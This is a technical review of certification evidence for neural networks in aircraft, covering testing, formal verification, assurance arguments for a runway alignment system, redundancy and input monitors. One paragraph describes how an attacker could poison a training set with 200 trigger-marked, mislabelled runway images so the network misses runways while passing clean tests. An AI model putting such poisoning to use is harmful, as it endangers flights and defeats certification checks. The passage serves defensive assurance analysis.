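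A network that steers an aircraft can also cause a shift itself, since its errors may take the aircraft to positions that rarely occur in recordings of good pilots. *LaWanle* (2026) describes the same problem in cars, where a network that imitates human drivers accumulates errors after it leaves the situations those drivers encountered. Tests in which the network controls a simulated vehicle can reveal this problem, unlike tests on more recordings of good pilots.

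The developer can hold some sites, seasons and cameras back from training and measure the loss on them to see how sensitive the network is to these known kinds of change. The developer can't collect data on unexpected changes before approval, so evidence about them has to come from service, and it takes time to accumulate. If the error rate doubles from 0.29% to 0.58%, 1,000 checked landings will contain about six errors instead of three, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 checked landings, there would be about 58 errors instead of 29, which would be a clear difference.

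### Faults from the development data

Gaps in the development data can make a network fail completely outside the range it learned. *Spec2Weights* (2026) reports that networks trained on Roman numerals from 1 to 999 got every numeral from 1,000 to 3,999 wrong, regardless of the random seed. Adding a few larger numerals to the qualification data would reveal this fault, which data with the same upper limit would miss.

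Wrong labels can also train a network to give wrong outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, such data is not high quality. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, note that labelling errors may affect some classes much more than others.

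Suppose the labelling system misses 30% of runways in snow, and the network learns to do the same. If snow appears in 1% of images in use, the overall error rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. In a test on 200 images of runways in snow, labelled correctly by another method, the network would fail on about 60, making the fault obvious.

A planted fault can go undetected in tests on clean qualification data. An attacker could add 200 images to a training set of 100,000, each labelled "no runway" but showing a runway with a small coloured square beside it. The network may learn to miss any runway with that square. Ordinary test images do not contain the square, so the network can score very well however many of them the developer uses.

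A tester would have to guess the trigger, and even a square of 10 by 10 pixels with only two colours allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Search programs can look for small patterns that change many answers, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none. The developer therefore needs evidence about the data, including who supplied each image, who checked it, and whether the training program used exactly the files that reviewers approved. Paul and colleagues required no such evidence for their Level D battery monitor.

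### Differences between the tested and the installed network

Developers usually train networks on powerful computers. To run a network on a smaller computer in an aircraft, they may store its numbers less precisely or remove some of its weights (pruning). Either change can alter its outputs, so Agogino and colleagues want evidence of performance for both the trained network and the executable version.

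Answers can change even without a conversion. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that a saved network, run again with the same software versions, changed its answer on three of 781 photographs. In all three cases, two classes had been almost tied. At a similar rate, about 38 answers would change in a test of 10,000 images. If half of those changes turn right answers into wrong ones and the other half do the opposite, the overall score stays the same. A developer should therefore compare the two versions image by image and check whether the new errors have something in common.

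Some conversion errors appear only after a long run. *Spec2Weights* tested networks with a common 16-bit number format that can store every whole number up to 2,048, but only even numbers just above that. One network solved mazes by adding 3 to a stored total at each step along a corridor. It began to make errors at 684 steps, when the total first reached a number the format could not store. In another 16-bit format, the errors began at 88 steps. In either format, the network would have passed every test with shorter corridors, however many were run.

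The most direct remedy is to repeat the qualification tests on the aircraft's own computer. This exposes errors that ordinary inputs trigger, though developers should also include rare conditions. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) reports its compressed networks' scores on both familiar and shifted data for this kind of comparison. For errors like the one in the maze, an engineer can instead calculate the largest value the network must store and check that it fits.

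### Is conventional software any better?

Conventional software can also fail after passing every test, as the "not a number" bug in the airspeed check shows, so it may seem unfair to hold these faults against neural networks.

Some of these faults have counterparts in conventional software. A program can fail when its surroundings change, and a compiler can introduce errors when it turns source code into an executable. DO-178C requires tests of the executable for this reason, and developers can test a converted network in the same way.

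The comparison with conventional programs does not hold for shortcuts, underspecification and planted faults, because people can read a conventional program. Two programmers may write different programs that pass the same tests, but a reviewer can find where the programs differ. If a program for detecting runways searched only for approach lights, the reviewer could see this in the code before any test failed. A program for Roman numerals contains a line that sets M to 1,000, and a reader can check that line without testing all 3,000 numbers above 999. A reader cannot check the weights of the network trained on numerals up to 999 in this way.

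A successful test is stronger evidence of future reliability when assessors are already confident that the program has no dangerous faults. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who sees *n* hours without a failure would put the chance of another 10*n* failure-free hours at 1 in 11, or 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the same test makes another 10*n* failure-free hours likely if assessors are already 95% confident that the program has no dangerous faults. For those assessors the chance is at least 96%, even on the least favourable assumption about the remaining 5%.

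The test raised the assessors' figure by only about one percentage point. Nearly all of their confidence came from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that assessors can justify such confidence in learned components, because nobody understands in enough detail how these components work. They noted in 2024 that researchers had begun to link groups of neurons to concepts, but considered this far from enough for assurance.

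Reviewers overlook bugs even in readable code, and Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C of why its evidence is enough. The 95% in the example is also a judgement that nobody can measure directly. But code review and testing can each reveal faults that the other misses. A developer who has only test results for a network has no second way to find the faults that testing misses.

### Grading the doubts

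Burton and Herd propose a way to record such weaknesses in an assurance argument. They build on a method that separates three kinds of assertion. An asserted context claims that the assumptions about the system and its surroundings are valid. An asserted solution claims that the evidence is trustworthy and appropriate, and an asserted inference claims that the conclusion follows from the evidence.

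They grade the uncertainty in each assertion as certainty, mild, severe or ignorance. Mild uncertainty allows a precise judgement, such as a probability with a confidence interval. Severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one, and ignorance allows none. The table shows part of their example, which pairs a network that recognises pedestrians with a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs.

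| Assertion | Doubt | Proposed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Solution: the range of inputs is well defined | Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment, and keep collecting observations |
| Context: unfamiliar inputs are well defined | The definition depends on the uncertain range of inputs | The same |
| Solution: the detector works | Unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define | Dedicated tests, including synthetic data |
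| Inference: the detector makes the system safer | Unfamiliar inputs may not be the main cause of failures | Safety analysis and targeted experiments |

Burton and Herd grade the first doubt as severe, and possibly as ignorance. They apply the grades at four levels, from lowest to highest: randomness in the world, statistical confidence, the validity of the evidence, and knowledge of how the system and its environment work. A robustness score can have a narrow confidence interval and still be weak at the upper two levels. In the approach-lights example, the 98% might be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point even if the inference that the network can find runways is false.

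The grades depend on judgement, and they do not give an authority a threshold for acceptance. Burton and Herd are also wary of combining numerical confidence values into one total, because those values are subjective too. They consider a convincing safety argument inconceivable with current methods if the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. They think one may be possible for a poorly understood network if its task is simple and well defined.

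The method only grades doubts that someone has raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for finding more. Each doubt is written as an exception to a claim. For example, the claim that the wind is within a drone's limits might hold unless the training data left out the wind around tall buildings, conditions have changed since, or the tests omitted turbulence. Gohar and colleagues found only six safety arguments with recorded doubts in 20 years of publications, so the checklist probably has gaps.

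## Can formal verification cover what tests miss?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that DO-178C treats verification as more than testing because testing alone cannot show that errors are absent. For some networks, formal verification can supply the evidence that testing cannot. It calculates from the weights how a network behaves on every input in a stated region, including untested inputs. It ends with a proof that a requirement holds throughout the region, a counterexample that violates it, or no answer.

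The usual requirement is local robustness, which means that no disturbance up to a size ε changes the network's answer for a given input. A proof of local robustness rules out all such disturbances, including any that a worst-case search might overlook. Testing every disturbance is infeasible, because a single image of 10,000 pixels has 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions if each pixel can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same.

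### Bounding the output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with its lowest and highest possible values. Take a toy network with two inputs and two neurons, which replace any negative result with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The network answers "runway" if *y* is above 0.25. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.3, *h*₁ is 0.8, *h*₂ is 0.2 and *y* is 0.6, so the answer is "runway". To find out whether a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each input could change it, the method works forward through the network:

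1. *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₂ is between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. *h*₁ is at least 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.
3. *h*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.
4. *y* is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at most 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.

These bounds are safe because each step allows for the worst combination, so no permitted input can push *y* outside them. But the lower bound of 0.2 is below 0.25, so the method fails to prove that the answer is stable. The answer is in fact stable, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is never negative in this region, which makes *y* equal to 2*x*₂ and keeps it between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower bound is too loose because step 2 takes *x*₁ to be 0.4 while step 3 takes it to be 0.6. Every layer can loosen the bounds in this way, and in a deep network they may become too wide to prove anything.

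If the program splits the region at *x*₁ = 0.5, the same four steps give a lower bound of 0.3 in each half, which completes the proof. Tighter methods such as CROWN carry formulas instead of numbers, so here *x*₁ cancels out and the bounds are exact. If a neuron's sum can be either negative or positive, CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again. Solvers remove this looseness by treating the two cases separately. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so a solver has to rule out most of them in large groups.

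### What current tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and took images of 150,528 values as input, but in some of the questions about it only one pixel could change. The difficulty of a question depends at least as much on how many inputs can vary as on the size of the network. In the table, a question counts as settled if the tool finds a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

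| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator joined to a network that checks its images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The photograph questions are harder than average because the team that proposed them removed those that a basic method could prove.

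Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, a tool proved that the classification would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

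Verification tools can be wrong. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one case for the winner. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A result very close to the limit may therefore not hold on the aircraft's computer. An authority would need evidence that the tool is reliable, or a proof checkable by a simpler, independent program. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

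### Why collision avoidance suits proof

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing an encounter between two aircraft and outputs five scores for the possible turn advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. The first attempts to check them took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a concrete encounter that engineers can examine.

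Each input to an aircraft collision avoidance network has a physical meaning, so engineers can write requirements as ranges of distance, angle and speed. For example, they can require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods for neural networks, calls such properties global because they cover all possible inputs, and uses air traffic collision avoidance as its example.

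Splitting the input ranges is also practical when a network has few inputs. Cutting each of five ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, and cutting each value's range in two gives a number of boxes with 925 digits.

### Checking a complete grid

Ten properties do not say what the right advice is in every encounter. For collision avoidance a complete specification does exist, in the form of tables that give the advice at each point of a grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, checked networks against such tables for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. A Safety Net combines a network with a lookup table of its mistakes:

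1. Developers train the network on every grid point. They hold no data back, because the task is to reproduce a known table.
2. They run the network on every grid point and compare its advice with the original table.
3. They store each point where the advice differs, together with the correct advice.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advice if there is any, and otherwise asks the network.

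| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size with lookup table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

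Without the lookup table, the vertical networks give the wrong advice at about 800,000 of 36 million grid points. The table corrects all of these errors, so no operational profile is needed to weight errors at the grid points.

Christensen and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has bearings 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a range of 5,000 feet shifts the other aircraft's position about 390 feet sideways. The original systems interpolate between grid points and may give different advice there. For an earlier Safety Net, Damour and others formally verified agreement across whole boxes between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

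The networks also cover only part of the real task. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers 0 to 600 knots. A grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network, so Christensen and colleagues warn against using these networks' sizes as estimates for a real product.

The memory saving is less convincing than the correctness argument. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table for the real ACAS X that needs at least 4 GiB. But a plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both arrays are smaller than the corresponding Safety Net, and neither requires certifying a network. A more compact lookup table could shrink the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB, but a network would have to save much more memory at full scale to justify its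 use.

### Steering between tested conditions

No complete table exists for a camera network, but developers can reduce the number of inputs by using one number to vary a whole image. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network only on images from clear weather and another on images from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons.

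At each of 133 positions on the arterial, the simulator rendered a clear image and an image of the full-strength condition. The images in between are blends:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_condition − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

CROWN divided the range of *s* into 16 pieces and bounded the steering in each. This took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating one test case. The strength could differ at every position, so testing every combination of just ten strengths per position would require 10¹³³ drives.

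The safety limit comes from the width of the lane. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side, and at 20 miles per hour a steady steering error of 0.84 degrees would use that up in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues certify a network if the disturbance can't change its steering by more than 0.84 degrees on average over the lap. On the highway, their verdicts agreed with the test drives in all six cases with a disturbance. But they chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives, so the arterial road is the fairer test.

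| Trained on | Condition on the arterial | Largest distance from lane centre in test drives | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| All four conditions | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| All four conditions | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| All four conditions | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The network trained on all four conditions drove well in fog and at night but failed certification in both. It failed because the calculation allows the strength of the fog or darkness to change from one position to the next, and some of these sequences exceed the limit. Real fog is patchy, but its strength is unlikely to vary in the worst possible order.

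The main finding is that checking only full-strength fog and low sun would have certified the arterial network trained only on clear images, although its calculated average steering change exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths. In fog, the average was 69% of the limit at full strength but 101% at a strength of 0.41. With low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 0.60. The car left its lane in drives at full strength, where the calculated average was within the limit, so Ghalan and colleagues' claim that the intermediate strengths explain the lane departures doesn't follow. The failures at intermediate strengths are still predictions, which the team plans to test by driving.

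The averaging can also hide a dangerous error. If the steering is wrong by ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions and unaffected at the other 131, the average is only 15% of the limit. An error that large would take the car out of its lane in 0.6 seconds if it persisted. The proof is valid for the average, but it is an assumption that an average within the limit keeps the car in its lane. The team first judged each network by its worst single position, but this rejected networks that drove well. The calculation also measures only the change from clear-weather steering, so it leaves out errors the network already makes in clear weather. The one certified case in the table used the car's entire margin in the test drives.

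Ghalan and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from one simulator, two roads and a single camera. They excluded rain because the simulator renders it with random changes that a blend cannot represent. They present the method as one part of a safety case.

### Why proofs about images still need representative data

A proof around a sampled image covers only that image's neighbourhood, which can be very small. In the 2026 competition, the best tools settled 99 of 100 questions about a camera moving in a room, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft on approach moves about 2.3 metres between frames, so such proofs around every frame would leave nearly all the flight path uncovered. ISO/IEC acknowledges that local guarantees do not extend to other samples.

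The disturbance model also has to match reality. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a range of pixel changes wide enough to include a night image also includes images that no camera could take. The images they produced with a physical formula for fog closely resembled the simulator's fog, but the network reacted to them far more strongly. Visual similarity is therefore not enough to validate a disturbance model, and the network's response to a half-strength blend should be compared with its response to real or rendered thin fog before anyone relies on the blend.

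Another approach is to attach an image generator to the network and prove properties over the generator's few inputs. The competition included a taxiing controller built this way. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the scene. Several tools settled all 60 questions about it. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a wet taxiway if the generator cannot produce one. The generator, rather than the data, therefore has to be representative.

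Even with a perfect disturbance model, the specification is missing, because no formula over pixel values defines "contains a runway", so researchers use labels instead. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes a runway classifier for verification experiments, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels because current methods cannot handle larger ones. An image counts as showing a runway if the runway fills more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it fills less than one. The experiment leaves out images in between, including those of distant runways that a landing system may need to find. It also samples only images the classifier gets right, so the proofs do not show how often it is wrong.

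Goodloe argues in *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems* that verification tools such as Reluplex and DeepPoly do not really help with the major challenge of assuring a network whose only specification is a large data set. He suggests elsewhere that researchers keep proving the same few properties because so few known properties are precise enough to check.

ISO/IEC treats formal methods as a complement to statistical ones, which is a narrower case than this criticism might suggest. According to its standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis. The standard still expects training data to represent the data in use. Goodloe is right that a robustness proof cannot show that a network recognises runways. But small disturbances have caused failures in otherwise accurate networks,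 and a proof, unlike a test, can rule out such failures for particular images.

### Which claims need a proof

The right evidence depends on whether engineers can state the requirement in terms of the network's inputs and whether the claim covers all inputs or only a proportion of them.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The network never gives a certain piece of advice within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed | Proof |
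| The system agrees with a finite table at every entry | A check of every entry |
| The network finds the runway on at least 99.9% of landings | Tests on representative data |
| On at least 99.9% of landings, a small camera error cannot change the answer | A proof for each image in a representative sample |
| The installed network stays within the proved limits despite rounding | A proof that includes rounding errors, and tests on the aircraft's computer |

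The fourth claim combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer draws one image at random from each of 2,995 landings, and a tool proves for every image that no camera error within the specification changes the network's answer. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most one image in 1,000 lacks this protection. The proof replaces a limited search for harmful errors at each image, but the one-in-1,000 figure still depends on how well the 2,995 landings represent future ones.

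## What happens when the argument is applied to a landing system?

The battery monitor was an easy first case for the Overarching Properties argument, because its failure had minor effects and its inputs were 25 numbers. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* applies the argument to a hypothetical Level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. Paul and colleagues chose this system from four candidates by scoring them on weighted criteria. Network complexity and publication prospects were among the most heavily weighted criteria, and existing verification evidence had a weight of zero. They wrote a detailed argument, but its premises still lack evidence.

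Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, send images to three perception units. Each unit has an input filter and a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. In one version a human can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody supervises it. The team treats a failure as catastrophic in both.

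### One runway, four kinds of light

The network and its images come from public research at Stanford University. In a flight simulator, researchers moved a Cessna 208B along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport and saved one image per second from a camera on the right wing.

They wanted to analyse the network with a verification tool, so they made the images very small. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to greyscale, divided it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each square. Then they shifted the values so that every image had the same average brightness. The resulting 128 numbers pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, so the network has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers. The design matches that of the taxiing network in which Julian and colleagues used small pixel changes to steer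 the aircraft off the centreline.

The 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images are split almost evenly among morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The researchers trained one network on each kind of light and a fifth on all the images. The table shows each network's loss, which combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
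|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues use the network trained on all four lighting conditions, which scores 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. More night images would probably not close the gap. The training set already has 45,118 of them, more than for any other condition, and the network trained only on night images does even worse at night. The shrunken night images may contain too little information, or the network may be too small to use it.

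The overall loss therefore depends on the share of operations at night. If the three daytime conditions are equally common, the loss is 3.9 when 5% of operations are at night, 6.4 when 25% are (an even mix of all four conditions), and 9.5 when 50% are.

The separate figures are also hard to interpret, because the loss adds squared metres to squared degrees. If it is a plain sum, a loss of 15.7 could come from a typical distance error of 4.0 metres with perfect angles, or a typical angle error of 4.0 degrees with perfect distances. It could also come from 99 almost perfect images in 100 and one that is wrong by 40 metres. Some of these cases are much more dangerous than others, so an authority would need the distance and angle errors reported separately, with the largest value of each.

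### What a perfect score would support

Nobody can say whether a loss of 15.7 is acceptable, because the requirements contain no tolerance. The system-level requirement is that the unit compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline during approach and landing. It omits the sideways distance, which the flight management system also needs. It also covers the approach, although every image shows an aircraft already on the runway. The team offers these requirements only as examples, but a test cannot support Correctness until someone writes down how large an error is acceptable.

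Suppose someone did, and all 26,396 test images were within the limit. If the images were independent, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 0.0001 errors per image, or 0.4 per hour at one image per second. Even if the system operates for only one minute in each flight hour, the bound is about 0.007 errors per flight hour, roughly seven million times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition. Most single errors would do no harm, but the developer would need other evidence to close a gap of that size.

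The images are not independent either, since they come from continuous runs along one runway. For a claim about runways in general, the sample size is one. Bougacha and colleagues collected 115,259 landing images, a little over half as many, but these show about 980 runways and come from five image sources. If a network worked on all 980 runways, and if they were a random sample, the developer could claim that it fails on at most 0.3% of runways. But Bougacha and colleagues chose busy airports with good imagery, so the developer would need a further argument to support even that claim.

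All the Stanford images come from a camera on the right wing, but two of the runway alignment system's three networks would receive images from the nose or the left wing, where the centreline appears in a different part of the picture. The test results therefore apply to at most one of the three networks.

### The revised argument

Applying the argument to camera images instead of battery readings exposed several gaps in its original premises. One was that they did not cover the heavy processing of each image before it reaches the network. If the aircraft's software averaged all the pixels in each square instead of the 16 brightest, the network would receive different numbers and its test results would no longer apply. Paul and colleagues now assume that images receive identical processing in development, in qualification and in service. Engineers have to verify this assumption separately,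 by conventional means.

The team also restored conditions it had dropped for the battery monitor. The argument for Correctness again covers the training process, and the argument for Intent requires development data without malicious or incorrect examples. The network is verified against the qualification data twice, first after training and optimisation and then after installation on the target computer or a suitable substitute.

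Development and qualification must use separate data. The separation applies in both directions, because testers who have seen the development data may be biased. Paul and colleagues count any testing needed to develop the network as part of development. Researchers used the 26,396 test images to compare five networks, so under this rule the images are probably development data, and the case has no qualification data yet.

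The new safety assessment links robustness to accidents. It names two failure conditions for the network itself:

- Robustness failure: noise, tilt or stretching that the training data did not include leads to a wrong distance or angle.
- Out-of-distribution input: the images change, for example after a camera update, the filter rejects them, and the network produces no output.

The first can lead to misleading steering data, and the second to a loss of steering data. Both are catastrophic if they affect the combined output of all three units. The team's failure conditions also include any network behaviour that can cause a failure at a higher level, such as a wrong answer to an ordinary image. The team calls such an answer "acceptable" for a network, since no network is always right, but the aircraft still needs protection from it.

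To prevent robustness failures, the team required the training data to include augmentation (altered copies of images) covering all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output under foreseeable operating conditions. A reviewer can check this by examining the files, without running the network. But the network can still fail on a variation that its training data include, as the night images show. A robustness test could check a requirement on the network's output, such as that a camera tilt of one degree must not move the estimated position by more than half a metre. The word "non-adversarial" in the team's requirement also excludes worst-case changes like those Julian and colleagues found. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave an analysis of its quality to others.

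### Three networks and a vote

A network cannot detect that its answer to a new image is wrong, because it has no information beyond its training. Paul and colleagues therefore rely on redundancy, which they describe as one simple solution among several. The flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The table shows what this check would catch if the system otherwise follows the majority.

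| Networks in error | Do all three disagree? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | No | The system follows the two correct networks |
| Two, with different wrong answers | Yes | Alarm after ten cycles |
| Two, with the same wrong answer | No | The system follows the wrong answer |
| Three, with the same wrong answer | No | The system follows the wrong answer |

The requirement does not specify how far apart two estimates must be to count as disagreeing. At one image per second, as in the Stanford data, ten cycles last ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second with a two-degree heading error drifts about ten metres sideways. The count restarts if two networks happen to agree for a single cycle. In the version without a human supervisor, an announcement achieves nothing unless another system responds to it.

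The larger problem is errors that the networks share. Suppose each network is wrong on a fraction *p* = 0.001 of images. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong at once is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003.

The true risk would be lower still, because two independent errors rarely agree. But if 10% of each network's errors are common to all three, the networks fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. This is over 30 times the estimate for independent errors, and the check raises no alarm if the wrong answers agree. With the same networks, only one in a million of each network's errors could be common to all three if the probability of a common error is to be 10⁻⁹ per image.

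Networks can be wrong on the same image without sharing a defect. Suppose each network is wrong on 0.01% of day images and 1.8% of night images, and 5% of use is at night. The average error rate is still about 0.001. Even if the errors are independent within each condition, at least two networks are wrong on about 0.00005 of images, 16 times the first figure. Nearly all of these double errors happen at night, when every network has a higher error rate.

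A developer could measure the share of common errors by running all three networks on the same landings, but the Stanford images come from one camera. Measuring it to the level required for a catastrophic failure condition would take far too long, as Butler and Finelli showed for programs that vote.

Monitors that work on different principles from a neural network share fewer of its weaknesses. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes three monitors for a neural network used on runways and taxiways. They use inertial sensors, GPS and conventional image processing. The system continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager can slow or stop the aircraft. Darkness doesn't affect GPS or inertial sensors, but the image-processing monitor may have the same trouble at night as the network. An error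 in the runway database could also mislead more than one monitor.

### Input monitors

An input monitor, like the filter in each perception unit, looks for inputs on which the network is unlikely to work. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe one for ADIMA, a system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft computer, with coloured LED lamps as the test case. ADIMA measures a device's voltage at several currents. A network called an autoencoder compresses this curve into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder that has learned from LED curves should reconstruct those well and the curve of a motor badly. For *m* measured values *x*ᵢ and reconstructed values *x̂*ᵢ, the error is

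*e* = (1/*m*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)².

If *e* is too high, the system rejects the device. Otherwise a second network identifies the colour. In the safety assessment, a wrong colour has no safety effect, but operating another device as if it were a lamp could start a fire, which Luettig and colleagues class as catastrophic. A developer who reported only how accurately the system recognises colours would leave out the more important result, which is how reliably it rejects devices that aren't lamps.

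A rejection test of such a monitor needs valid inputs that the developer did not use to set the threshold, and devices that the monitor should reject. If it rejects all 300 such devices in a test, the 3/*n* rule supports a miss rate of at most 1%, but only for devices chosen in the same way. An ordinary diode is probably harder to reject than a motor because its curve resembles that of an LED. Testers can sample valid inputs from the operational design domain, but they have no complete list of inputs outside it.

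Detecting unfamiliar inputs would not fix the runway alignment network's poor performance on night images. Its training data include many night images, so a filter would probably accept them as familiar.

A filter can also cause the data loss it should help prevent. Suppose each of three filters wrongly rejects 1% of valid images. If these mistakes are independent, all three filters reject at once on one image in a million. If a tenth of the mistakes come from low sun that affects all three cameras, all three do so on one image in 1,000. A short gap in the data may be harmless, but low sun can last for the whole landing.

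Because monitors only work during operation, developers also need evidence from before approval. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) combines statistical analysis of a similar centreline-tracking network with a monitoring architecture.

### Questions without an answer

Paul and colleagues end with a list of open questions:

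- How can engineers define off-nominal inputs when the inputs are complex?
- How can they give a network a failure probability, as they do for a conventional sensor?
- How can they test efficiently whether data represent complex operating conditions?
- How can they reliably detect a network's failures in operation?
- Can the argument include some explanation of how the network works?

The first four are gaps in the case itself. For example, without a failure probability, the 0.001 in the redundancy calculation remains an assumption. The team concludes that its approach is a good foundation but needs much more work to become robust and practicable. That conclusion seems right for the argument, which helped the team find problems it had missed with the battery monitor. But the case provides no evidence about the network that an authority could accept at Level A.

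### Landing guidance tested in flight

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is a joint study by the Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA that draws on a working system and real flights. Daedalean's system guides small aircraft from two nautical miles before the runway to 0.3 nautical miles from it. Its operating limits require daylight, with the sun more than five degrees above the horizon, and visibility of at least four kilometres.

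One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. A second receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and describes the runway's shape with six numbers, such as the position of the point where its edges would meet. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which it looks up in a database. The second network's answers are easy to check because the display draws the predicted edges over the camera image, which isn't possible with a distance calculated directly from 128 grey squares. If the lines match the runway and the width is correct, the position is right.

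The second network is really an ensemble of four networks, which differ only in their random starting weights. Each predicts a value and its own uncertainty. For a single quantity, the combined uncertainty is

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the four predictions.

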